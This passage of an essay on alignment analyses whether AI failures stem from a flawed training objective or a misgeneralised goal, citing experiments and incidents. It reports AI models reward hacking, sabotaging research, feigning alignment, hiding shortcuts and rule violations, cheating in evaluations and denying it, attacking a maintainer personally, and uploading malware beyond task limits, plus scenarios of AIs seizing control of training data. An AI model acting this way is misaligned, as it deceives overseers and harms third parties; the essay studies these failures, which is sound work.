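It is still hard to say which problem the late version of o3 has. If we treat the grader's verdict as X and the leadership's wishes as V, the model follows X where the two conflict, which looks like the first problem. But the grader in the documents was fictional, and the promise test was an evaluation, so no training reward depended on the result. The model acted on a belief about what graders reward. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as protection against being modified, since both could produce the percentages in the table. The first kind of model has a Y close to X, while the second is a downstream daemon.

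## Why are the two problems run together, and which arguments belong to which?

The late version of o3 is hard to classify even though researchers designed an experiment to probe its motives. Most arguments about AI risk rest on much less evidence, because they concern imagined systems described in a sentence or two. It is often unclear from these descriptions whether the fault lies in X or in Y.

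### One word for two things

Researchers call both X and Y objectives, but the two rank different things. X ranks policies. It scores everything a robot did in a ten-hour shift, and training uses that score to choose between the robot's policy and others. Y ranks the options open to a single robot, such as sweeping this corner or opening that bin.

Christiano noticed himself sliding between these meanings in his 2021 interview with Filan. He had described a plan to develop an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that has internalised it. Filan asked whether he meant an objective for the system to adopt, rather than an objective over systems. Christiano said yes, then added that "we're sort of equivocating in this way that reveals problematicness or something". He explained that the objective in the first step ranks systems or rewards behaviour, and the hope is that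 the system then adopts the same objective, or some reflection of it, to rank its own actions.

Even "Y matches X" can mean several things. A robot that pursues a high camera score, like other reward-seekers, might pursue it for today's shift, for all its future shifts, or for every robot in the building.

Designers give the objective only to the training algorithm, but the double meaning also makes it easy to assume that the AI itself will pursue that objective, as Turner warned.

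Christiano mostly uses "outer" and "inner" for the steps of plans like the one above. He doesn't think people can generally look at a system and point to the part that is outer alignment. Others use the words to diagnose what has gone wrong in a system, and they often disagree about the diagnosis.

### The same good start and the same bad end

A system with either problem can perform well during training, so good performance does little to rule out either one. Christiano compares a misaligned AI to an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. Such an employee can still do a lot of good work if the employer designs the reviews so that good work is the best way to pass them. An employee with a secret long-term plan might hand in the same work for a different reason.

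Bad behaviour can be just as ambiguous. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, competently answered questions that its developers didn't intend it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, conjectured that the model had learned the wrong goal from adequate rewards. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, repeat this as a speculative example. But the model would have given the same answers if raters had rewarded them, in which case the fault would lie in X.

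The two problems can also end in the same disaster. In Christiano's example, the warehouse AI tampers with the logistics figures because it wants good ones to reach the data centre. People catch it and add the incident to the training data, marked as bad. The AI could learn to stop tampering, or it could learn to prevent anyone from recording the incident next time. If many AIs learn the second lesson, they share an interest in permanently controlling the data that flows into the data centres.

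He contrasts this with a network that wants paperclips and does good work so that people will build more networks like it. This network doesn't care about logistics figures, so it can cut the cable that carries them, as long as it keeps the data centre and can take over more computers. Christiano called this route "radically more speculative", but said that both routes "lead to basically the same place". Someone whose main concern is whether AI systems will seize control has little reason to distinguish them.

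### Two stories about paperclips

In the best-known thought experiment about AI risk, a very capable AI turns everything within reach into paperclips. In the version most people have heard, it does this because someone told it to make as many paperclips as possible. That version is an example of the first problem, because the AI optimises X, the number of paperclips, and X leaves out everything else that people care about.

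Yudkowsky, who introduced the example on a mailing list, has since said that he intended a different lesson. In his version, people give the AI a goal other than making paperclips, but its internal processes settle on one that seems completely arbitrary to a human, such as making as many tiny molecular squiggles as possible. This is an example of the second problem. Some writers now call the example the "squiggle maximizer" so that readers don't assume somebody wanted the paperclips.

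Other uses of the example leave the cause open. Christiano described to Filan a stereotypical bad case in which the AI wanted paperclips and humanity wanted to flourish, but he didn't say how the AI came to want them. Carlsmith uses "paperclips" for any outcome that is about as good as random, so the word doesn't identify which problem caused it.

### Soares's two unfriendly AIs

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained about a related confusion in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023). He imagines two AIs that behave alike in training. Both tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen to their troubles.

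- The drugging AI cares about "making people happy", but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is capable enough, it forces each person into a separate, heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates.
- The hoarding AI was never trying to make people happy. It has a mixture of goals, including basic desires for energy and memory, which happened to balance out as cheerful behaviour in training. Greater capability upsets the balance, and it spends most of the universe on things that involve little happiness.

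Soares does not use these names, and he says his list is incomplete. An AI might want something else entirely and behave well because it knows people would otherwise shut it down, or its goals might change as it reflects on them. One AI could also have both faults, using most of the universe's resources for energy and memory and a small fraction for drugged, human-like shells.

He thinks the two faults need different fixes. Developers have to make the drugging AI's concept match theirs, even in extreme situations that only a powerful AI could bring about. They have to get the hoarding AI to care about one concept, rather than have a mix of drives whose balance happens to produce the right behaviour.

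Soares dislikes the term "goal misgeneralisation" for either case, and thinks it fits the hoarding AI worst. He argues that a mind has to have a concept before it can extend it wrongly. Our ancestors weren't mentally aiming at genetic fitness, so their descendants didn't misapply that aim when they invented condoms. Steve Byrnes replied that he uses "generalisation" to mean only that an agent learns in some situations and acts in others, and "mis" to mean wrong by the programmer's standards. Another commenter thought the word still suggested a natural, correct way to generalise. He proposed "malgeneralisation", but worried that people would think it implied malice.

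The commenters also disagreed about what Soares had distinguished. One thought it was simply outer versus inner misalignment. A second replied that both AIs were cases of outer misalignment. A third saw the drugging AI as a special case of the hoarding AI, since both had the wrong goal and differed only in how tidy that goal was. Another, who co-wrote an early formal definition of goal misgeneralisation, called the drugging AI a case of misspecification. He wrote that if developers reward an AI for making people happy and it does so with drugs, it is doing fine on its training objective.

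They could all find support in the example because Soares never specified X. Suppose we score each AI's later behaviour by the original X, as in the test from the first section:

| What X measures | The drugging AI | The hoarding AI |
|---|---|---|
| How happy people say they are | People on opiates may report bliss, so the score is high: first problem | Low score: second problem |
| The verdict of a judge who would never accept drugged captivity | Low score: second problem | Low score: second problem |

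Soares distinguishes an AI with one clear but wrong goal from an AI with a mess of goals. This differs from the distinction between X and Y, because both are descriptions of Y, and either could be true whether or not Y matches X.

### Does mixing them up make dismissal easier?

Soares often meets people who think the drugging AI has a "skill issue", meaning that a smarter AI would know what we meant by "make people happy". GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people doesn't count. He fears that people who treat both AIs as examples of one problem will dismiss the whole problem for this reason.

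A commenter objected that the dismissal has a different source. People who make it miss the difference between an AI knowing something and caring about it, and they would make the same mistake about either AI on its own. This seems right about the drugging AI, which may understand perfectly well what people mean by happiness and still pursue its own version. But separating the cases does help with the hoarding AI, because the dismissal is irrelevant there. The hoarding AI isn't pursuing happiness under any definition, so a better definition wouldn't change its goals.

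Soares's example of the confusion is the paper by Ngo and colleagues, which he says mixes the two cases together as "goal misgeneralization". They define the term as competently advancing a high-level goal that isn't the intended one, which covers both of Soares's AIs. The March 2025 revision, released after his essay, acknowledges that a policy may learn several goals that interact in complicated ways, but it doesn't make this a separate kind of failure.

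The revision is more careful about the difference between X and Y. It gives three reasons why training might reinforce a goal that people don't want:

1. The rewards are wrong in the same way across many tasks. If human raters regularly reward convincing falsehoods, a policy may learn the goal of being convincing.
2. The policy fixates on the mechanism that delivers the reward, such as the number that the supervisor records. This can happen even if the rewards themselves are correct.
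3. Some feature of the environment happens to accompany reward. Many tasks require resources, for example, so training may reinforce a goal of acquiring resources.

The first reason involves a flaw in X that carries over to Y. The second reason belongs with the reward-seeking cases, and how we classify those depends on whether X means the task or the recorded number. The third reason is the plainest form of the second problem, and the paper traces its own examples of goal misgeneralisation to this reason.

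Inconsistent use of the term "inner alignment" adds to the confusion. Hubinger and colleagues use it to mean that Y matches X. Ngo and colleagues use it for the problem of getting policies to learn desirable goals, which compares Y with what people want. If raters reward convincing falsehoods, a policy that learns from them to be convincing is inner aligned in the first sense but not in the second.

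### The fragility of value

We can sort the arguments by supposing that one problem is solved and checking whether each argument still gives us reason to expect trouble. If it does when X equals V, as with the infallible inspector, it bears on the second problem. If it does when Y equals X, so that the policy faithfully pursues its score, it bears on the first.

One of the oldest arguments is Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. He wrote that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. Losing one part of what people value could be enough to cause this. A mind without boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. If the wish for contact with reality were lost, people might spend their lives inside machines that simulate experiences. And without consciousness, nobody would exist to enjoy anything.

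Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning as an extreme case of Goodhart's law. Write G for the goal that something is optimising. In familiar situations, G and V go together. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger space, where the correlation may disappear. If it disappears completely, the fact that a state *s* scores as high as possible on G is no evidence about its true worth:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,V(s) \mid G(s) \text{ is as high as possible}\,] = \mathbb{E}\,[\,V(s)\,]$$

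The right-hand side is the average worth of a random state in the larger space. Since a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing, we should expect the optimiser to produce a state of roughly that worth.

Carlsmith borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander about the trains around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take. Beyond that stretch, the red line ends in Richmond and the green line in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

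The equation assumes that the correlation disappears, and Carlsmith says the argument needs an explanation of when and why this happens. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of small difference. Other small differences might do much less damage.

Grace has also compared human values to human faces. Machine learning systems learned to generate realistic faces without leaving out anything important, so perhaps they can learn values too. Soares responded by asking what happens if you request the most face-like image possible. A commenter replied that image generators sample from realistic faces and don't maximise a "faceness" score. Another commenter answered that people want a model of human values in order to optimise for what it recommends, so it has to withstand much more optimisation pressure than a model that produces typical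 examples. Fragility therefore depends on how hard something optimises G, as well as on how accurate G is.

The argument may also prove too much. Carlsmith has friends who would happily endorse a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of life in experience machines. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree on most everyday questions, but at the extreme the first view favours bliss everywhere and the second favours nothing existing. If every small difference in values were fatal, most people's ideal futures would be worthless to one another. Carlsmith thinks many people would create futures far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, either small differences are often survivable, or differences between humans are less dangerous for some reason that defenders of the argument need to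 explain.

The fragility of value argument passes both tests, because G can be X or Y. If G is X, the argument supports concern about the first problem, provided that designers get X slightly wrong and something optimises X to extremes. It is a mistake to apply the argument to Y without separate evidence that Y will be wrong and that the trained policy will optimise it to extremes. The fragility of value is not evidence for either claim, and a trained policy might have no goal or might pursue one only moderately.

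Yudkowsky has a separate argument for why a system optimised for X might pursue Y. If an AI has a false belief, he says, reality "hits back" against its wrong predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training cases and is wrong elsewhere. This argument is about how training selects Y, so it would apply even if X were perfect.

### Should an agent care about evaluations?

Turner and Rohin Shah, first author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, had a long exchange in 2022 about an argument that can also apply to either problem. Turner criticised a design with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that rates them. In this design, outer alignment means finding a good enough grader, and inner alignment means training the actor to propose plans that the grader rates as highly as possible.

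Suppose the designers want diamonds. An actor that is perfectly inner aligned in this sense cares about the grader's ratings, and about diamonds only as a way to get high ratings. It will therefore search for plans that fool the grader. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against such an actor.

Turner compared two imaginary children whose mother wants them to take school seriously. Evaluation-child cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard, so he has a reason to look for ways to fool her. Value-child cares about working hard. Turner thought designers should aim for something like value-child.

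Shah replied that Turner had considered only half of a more general argument. A useful AI has to select its plans very strongly, and if it selects them for something slightly different from what people want, the results will be bad. An agent like evaluation-child may therefore trick the evaluator, and an agent like value-child may have values other than the ones people meant to instil. The mother might end up with an almost-value-child who loves difficult challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah thought that nobody could recommend one design over the other without comparing both risks.

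Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. He expected that two people fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent. A grader has much less room for error, because overrating a single plan is enough to cause failure if the actor is looking for exactly that plan. Shah agreed that values needn't be perfect, but pointed to larger errors than a preference for one colour. People might accidentally reward an AI for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and it would later fill the universe with quartz.

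Another commenter thought Turner and Shah were answering different questions. Turner was asking how a finished agent should think, while Shah's point about wrong values concerned how to get an agent to think that way. That is difficult for both designs, since an actor could also fail to care about its grader.

If X is the grader's verdict, tricking the evaluator is the first problem and having the wrong values is the second. Both follow from the premise that strong selection for a slightly wrong target is dangerous, so this premise can't show by itself which problem a system has. Turner also said that his argument concerns agents that care about their ratings. Developers who use a grader only to give out rewards in training may not produce such an agent. His argument applies to their systems only if the policy comes to pursue reward, which he thought was unlikely.

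### "A smart AI will know what we mean"

The "skill issue" reply has a sound premise, that an AI powerful enough to transform the world will probably understand what people mean by happiness. Soares agrees, but he makes a partial exception for the goal he would ultimately want an AI to have, which is an idealised version of what humanity would want on reflection. An AI has less to learn from here, because people have written much less about what a truly excellent universe would be like than about happy people.

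An AI's understanding of people could help with the first problem. Designers who can't write down V might use a model that understands it to help score behaviour, which would bring X closer to V. But the understanding helps only if it shapes X. If a policy pursues a flawed X, greater ability can make its behaviour worse. Ngo and colleagues cite studies of models that received examples with false labels. Smaller models commonly ignored the labels, while larger ones could detect the consistent error and copied it, producing more falsehoods.

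The reply fails when people use it against the second problem, because a model doesn't choose its own goals. Training selects them for high scores and for features such as simplicity, and a goal doesn't win merely because the model knows that people would prefer it. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that plans using two learned models, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that estimates how good the result is:

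$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(s' \mid s,\,a)}\,[\,\hat{r}(s')\,]$$

Here *a* is an action, *s* the present situation, *s′* the next one, *p* the model that makes predictions and r̂ the model that estimates how good a result is. Better knowledge of the world, including of what people want, improves *p*. If r̂ is wrong, improving *p* makes the policy better at getting the wrong thing. According to Soares, the AI can have an explicit understanding of happiness while a quite different concept guides its actions.

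The reply still counts somewhat against claims that AI will lack human concepts. This matters if training can reach good goals more easily when the system already has the relevant concepts, but that is a claim about how training selects goals, and it needs separate evidence.

### Instrumental convergence

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources, influencing other agents and preserving one's own goals, are useful for almost any final goal. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" expresses the same idea.

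As Ngo and colleagues explain, Turner and co-authors gave the thesis a formal version in 2021. They measure the power of a situation by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \mathbb{E}_R\,[\,B_R(s)\,]$$

In simplified form, B_R(s) is the best result an agent can get from situation *s* if its reward function is R. In an invented example, an agent chooses between two doors. Behind the left door it gets switched off, which is a single outcome. Behind the right door it stays on and can choose among three outcomes. If each of the four outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1, the agent gets 0.5 on average by going left and 0.75 by going right, since the highest of three random numbers averages 0.75. The best of the four outcomes is behind the right door three times out of four. With 99 outcomes behind that door, the best outcome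 would be there 99% of the time.

The agent goes right for most rewards, though not all, because more options lie that way. This tendency can make either problem more serious, since an AI that pursues a flawed X has a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, and so does an AI that pursues an unrelated Y. An AI whose goal was exactly V would have a similar reason, so instrumental convergence can't show that X or Y is wrong. It does give a reason to expect that a wrong goal will be dangerous once a capable planner has it.

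It also requires a planner with a fairly broad goal. An AI whose only goal is to fetch one cup of coffee needs to survive just until it has done so. A reflex that covers the camera has no goal that survival would serve, although it still causes the first problem.

The fact that most goals favour power doesn't show that training will produce power-seeking AI, though people often infer this. Training doesn't pick a policy's goal at random, the way we drew the rewards in the example. Ngo and colleagues argue separately that training might reinforce resource acquisition as a goal in itself, because many tasks require resources. That is a claim about how training forms Y, and it could be true of a policy that never reasons about useful subgoals.

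The argument from instrumental convergence to deceptive downstream daemons belongs specifically to the second problem. If a situationally aware policy pursues a long-term Y, scoring well on X is a useful subgoal. A policy that pursues only a high score on the current task doesn't need this reasoning to aim for the score.

### "We would simply not ask for that"

This is the natural reply to the popular version of the paperclip story. It is about the choice of X, so it applies to the first problem. It is partly right, since no sensible company would make the number of paperclips its AI's only objective.

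The first problem can also arise from requests that sound reasonable. Ngo and colleagues imagine rewarding policies for making money on the stock market, producing new scientific findings, or developing widely used software. The policies might get the most reward by manipulating the market, falsifying data, or designing addictive interfaces.

Correcting each objective when it fails may not be enough, as Christiano explained to Filan. Suppose people score an AI every week, and it gets a good score by fooling them about what happened that week. They can start penalising anything that looks bad a month later. This solves every problem they have seen so far, but it leaves deception that takes longer or is more elaborate than anything they have seen. Eventually the AIs may find it easiest to fool people permanently, or to take control of the scoring before anyone finds out. Christiano doesn't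 think it would be obviously foolish to keep extending the time limit, because in any given year it may be hard to tell whether the AIs could succeed at this.

He also thought the COVID-19 pandemic should make people wary of sentences that begin "Why don't they just…". Governments failed to take many obvious steps that people would have confidently expected of them beforehand. New things are hard to do, people have competing concerns, and basic questions can become political. He put the response at around the 25th percentile of what he had expected. This is evidence about institutions rather than AI, but it is relevant to the reply, which is a prediction about what institutions will do.

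The reply doesn't address the second problem, where nobody asks for Y. In Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story, the designers have already followed the advice and asked for something other than paperclips.

### "The system only does what it was trained to do"

People often say this to reassure others, and in one sense it is true of the robot that covers its camera. If the training rooms contained a reachable camera and a cloth, training rewarded the robot for covering the lens, and it does so. The designers are unhappy about that very behaviour. The sentence is reassuring only if X equals V, and the first problem is that X and V differ.

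Applied to the second problem, the sentence conflates the claim that training shaped the policy with the claim that the policy will keep doing what the designers trained it for in new situations. The first claim is true of every trained system and doesn't imply the second. The dust-scattering robot, for example, never scattered dust in training, because the bins there were sealed.

Policies also generalise beyond their training in desirable ways. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it followed them in French too. Ngo and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned a concept of obedience that applied across languages. Its behaviour in French depended on what it had learned from the English examples, and nobody could have worked out what that was from its English scores alone.

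A more technical version of the same reassurance rests on an assumption behind many guarantees in machine learning, that the situations a system meets in use come from the same distribution as those in training. A sudden change of behaviour after deployment would then be surprising. But the assumption fails if the policy can detect that it has left training, or if it has gained powers that it never had there.

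| Argument | Premise | Where it applies | What goes wrong when people move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is fragile | Extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong goal destroys most of what people value | The first problem, if something optimises a flawed X to extremes | For the second problem, it assumes that training produces an extreme optimiser with a wrong Y |
| The agent will trick its evaluator | An agent that cares about ratings will look for plans that fool the grader | The first problem, if the ratings are X | An agent with the wrong values may have no interest in ratings |
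| A smart AI will know what we mean | Capable AI understands human concepts | A partial answer to the first problem, if designers can use that understanding to improve X | Knowing what people want doesn't make it the policy's goal |
| Instrumental convergence | Power is useful for almost any broad goal | The severity of either problem, if the policy plans | It can't show that X or Y is wrong, or that training produces a planner |
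| We would simply not ask for that | Designers choose X | A partial answer to the first problem | Nobody chose Y |
| It only does what it was trained to do | Training shaped the policy's behaviour | A faithful optimiser of X, which is harmless only if X equals V | Training scores don't settle what the policy does in new situations |

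## Can experiments tell the two problems apart?

Training scores don't show what a policy will do in new situations. An experiment can sometimes reveal this by putting the system in a situation where X, V and Y favour different actions.

Evidence of the first problem is behaviour that scores high on X but is bad by the standard of V. Evidence of the second is behaviour that consistently gives up X to pursue some Y, and that involves planning. Consistency matters because a single lapse could be a mistake, and planning matters because a reflex can also score poorly on X in an unfamiliar environment without the system aiming at anything.

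*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) separates the problems by score in much the same way. Shah and colleagues add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They would judge this by how quickly someone could tune it to do the task.

These criteria can miss a deceptive policy, which gives up nothing on X while it thinks it might be in a test.

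### Why one failure usually fits both

Anthropic cites an incident in which a human maintainer of the charting library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. If training had rewarded agents for getting code accepted, the agent was pursuing a badly chosen X, which would be the first problem. If training had rewarded good code, the agent may have learned to pursue acceptance because the two usually went together, which would be the second problem. It may also have been imitating aggrieved programmers in its training text, without any settled goal.

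To choose between these explanations, an investigator needs to know what training rewarded and how the agent behaves when writing good code and getting code accepted require different actions. Outsiders rarely know what training rewarded, and one incident can't establish how the agent behaves in such cases. Shah and colleagues imagined a far more capable agent that fits the second explanation. Its developers train it to write useful code, but it learns the goal of getting people to click "merge", and it eventually steals billions of dollars to bribe them.

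Knowing how developers trained a system may still not be enough to tell the two problems apart. InstructGPT gave advice on committing crimes, and classifying this behaviour depended on whether raters had rewarded such answers. They might have, since the developers had told them to put helpfulness above harmlessness. But one developer guessed that the raters had disagreed and that the rewards were noisy. In that case X did not clearly favour or penalise such answers, and Shah and colleagues left the example unclassified.

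Some researchers use categories that cover both problems. According to *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, Google's Gemini 3 broke an explicit rule in its instructions after a software tool returned an unexpected response. The model had identified a way to comply in its reasoning, and it concealed the violation from the user. The essay calls this "scheming-lite", a term for behaviour that fits either the knowing pursuit of misaligned goals or the deliberate exploitation of a reward mechanism. The term describes the behaviour well but does not identify its cause.

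### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by training their own system on a reward they know is correct. Langosco and colleagues did this with CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns ten points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

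The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It missed reward it could have collected, and the reward was exactly what the designers intended, so the fault wasn't in X.

Counting coins can hide this result, because an agent that runs right will hit some of them by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline that chose at random among moves to the right got it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment with another learning algorithm and found that their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible.

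Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right. Both goals had produced the same behaviour in training, so the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

The training method also uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest for positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. One training run had therefore produced two different stand-ins for X, one in the network that acts and one in the network that evaluates.

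Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. This fits the explanation that the original levels had left the goal ambiguous. It also shows that the remedy can be a small change to the training levels when designers know which feature to vary.

In a maze experiment, the same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape. The training reward did not have to distinguish the two, because the target was always both yellow and a line.

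### The agent that followed its partner

Shah and colleagues describe an even clearer case of an agent giving up X. In a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with each attempt. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the partner, and to remember the order if the partner disappeared.

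For the test, the researchers replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and lost more and more reward. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's skill at following made the result worse. The agent also received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem and try another order.

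When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. That was incompetence, because the agent no longer did anything coherent.

Other researchers had built this agent to study how agents learn from one another, and the problem turned up unintentionally in their work. Many of the paper's other examples were deliberately constructed to show such failures, and Shah and colleagues say that these provide little information about how likely the failures are in practice.

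One of those examples involves no reinforcement learning. The researchers showed the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown values, in which the computer asked for each value before giving the answer. When they asked Gopher for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

### Are these agents consequentialists?

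Gopher's question looks more like a copied pattern than an attempt to achieve something. Shah and colleagues still count it as goal misgeneralisation, because they define a goal as any task that a system's behaviour can be seen as performing well. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

Langosco and colleagues did propose a way to measure whether behaviour is directed at a goal. They compare two explanations of a record of behaviour, τ. On one, the system is an agent pursuing some goal R. On the other, it is a "device" following some fixed rule *d*:

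$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Each η measures how plausible a goal or rule is before anyone looks at the behaviour. If the left-hand quantity is larger and the reward is low, the system counts as competently pursuing the wrong goal.

They tried this on a small grid. One policy always went to where the goal had been in training, and the goal explanation made its behaviour millions of times more probable than the fixed-rule explanation did. Another policy had memorised a route and moved at random when off it, and the method gave it only about a 7% chance of being an agent. But the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger worlds. The method also tests which description best fits the behaviour, so a policy could pass by following a simple rule, such as moving towards one corner, without predicting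 any consequences.

A tendency to press "right" and jump over obstacles would explain most of what the CoinRun agent did, including its passage through the wall. The maze agents are somewhat better candidates for systems that pursue a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained one with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it still went to that corner in new mazes after they moved the cheese. Reaching a corner of an unfamiliar maze takes detours, but the agent had trained on many mazes and could have learned a general habit for getting through them.

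A third game gives mixed evidence. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of a round trying to reach the keys it already had, because the game displayed them in a corner of the screen. That behaviour could come from a planner with a poor model of the game or from a reflex triggered by pictures of keys.

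Blocking the usual route would be a better test. Researchers could build a CoinRun level in which the only way to the right-hand end begins with a long walk to the left, or put the anti-expert behind a barrier so that following it requires a detour. A consequentialist agent would tend to find the new route, while an agent acting on reflex would push against the obstacle. The test would be informative only if training had contained nothing similar. Until someone runs tests like these, the existing experiments are strong evidence that a correct X can produce competent behaviour aimed at something else, but weak evidence that it produces planners. The broader term "goal misgeneralisation" therefore suits them, whether or not Soares's objection to the word is right.

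### When cheating spreads

These experiments began with a sound reward, but MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) started with a flawed one in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could exploit. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

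The model also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded, in situations that had nothing to do with passing programming tests. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with malicious users, and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers had it work on code for their own project, it tried to sabotage the work.

The cheating is an example of the first problem, since the model got high scores without doing the work. The behaviour that followed looks more like the second, because training on X had produced tendencies that X did not reward. A flaw in X may therefore contribute to a bad Y, even when Y differs from what the flaw rewarded.

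In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Both versions cheated for the same rewards, so the rewards alone can't explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions comes to treat itself as the kind of character that does bad things, much as in Amodei's account of personas.

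This would make the model consistent in the sense that it misbehaves across many tasks, but it wouldn't show that the model plans towards a single outcome. It might be playing a villain separately in each conversation. To find out, researchers could offer it choices in which cheating, sabotage and a high score conflict, and see whether it keeps choosing the same one over the others.

### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

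Researchers often rely on a model's written reasoning to learn what it was trying to do, but training can make that evidence less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

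Over the same period, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. If those signs are proportional to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would have been 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention a smaller share of its shortcuts.

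The result is evidence of the first problem. The designers wanted fewer shortcuts, but part of X now favoured reasoning that did not mention shortcuts, and training produced such reasoning. The model need not have wanted to hide anything, because the penalty would make even a system with no goals write certain words less often.

Researchers could check for concealment by making some copies of the model believe that nobody reads their reasoning. A model that was hiding its shortcuts might start mentioning them again, while one that had merely lost the habit of mentioning them would stay silent. But a model could also hide its shortcuts because doing so helps it score well, so evidence for a separate Y would require a situation in which the model gave up some of its score to pursue Y.

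Models also cheat in ordinary evaluations without disclosing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined tests in which models hack a simulated system to find a secret string of characters. Every model tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the software running the test. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which the institute takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

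The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. In some cases they considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When the institute asked them afterwards, they did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, and the institute's use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

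Finding a flag by a forbidden route resembles the first problem only if training rewarded flags regardless of how models found them. The institute observed only the tests, so it could not check this. Developers could help by scoring the same records of behaviour with the rewards they used in training. High scores would point to a flaw in X. Low scores would make a misgeneralised goal more plausible, but would not show that the model was planning towards it.

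### The models that reached the real internet

Anthropic investigated its own models more closely because it could restart them from the middle of an incident. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems while looking for flags. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it to them.

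Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described all of this as a simulation.

In July, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It later concluded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence on its own, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

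The researchers then edited the record of the incident and let the model continue from there:

| What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the target was real, just before the model committed to the upload | It said the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the test about 45% of the time |
| Stated outright that the connection led to the live internet | It never uploaded the software by the original route, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to do so |
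| Reminded it of the limits of the task immediately before its next action | It stopped 90% of the time |
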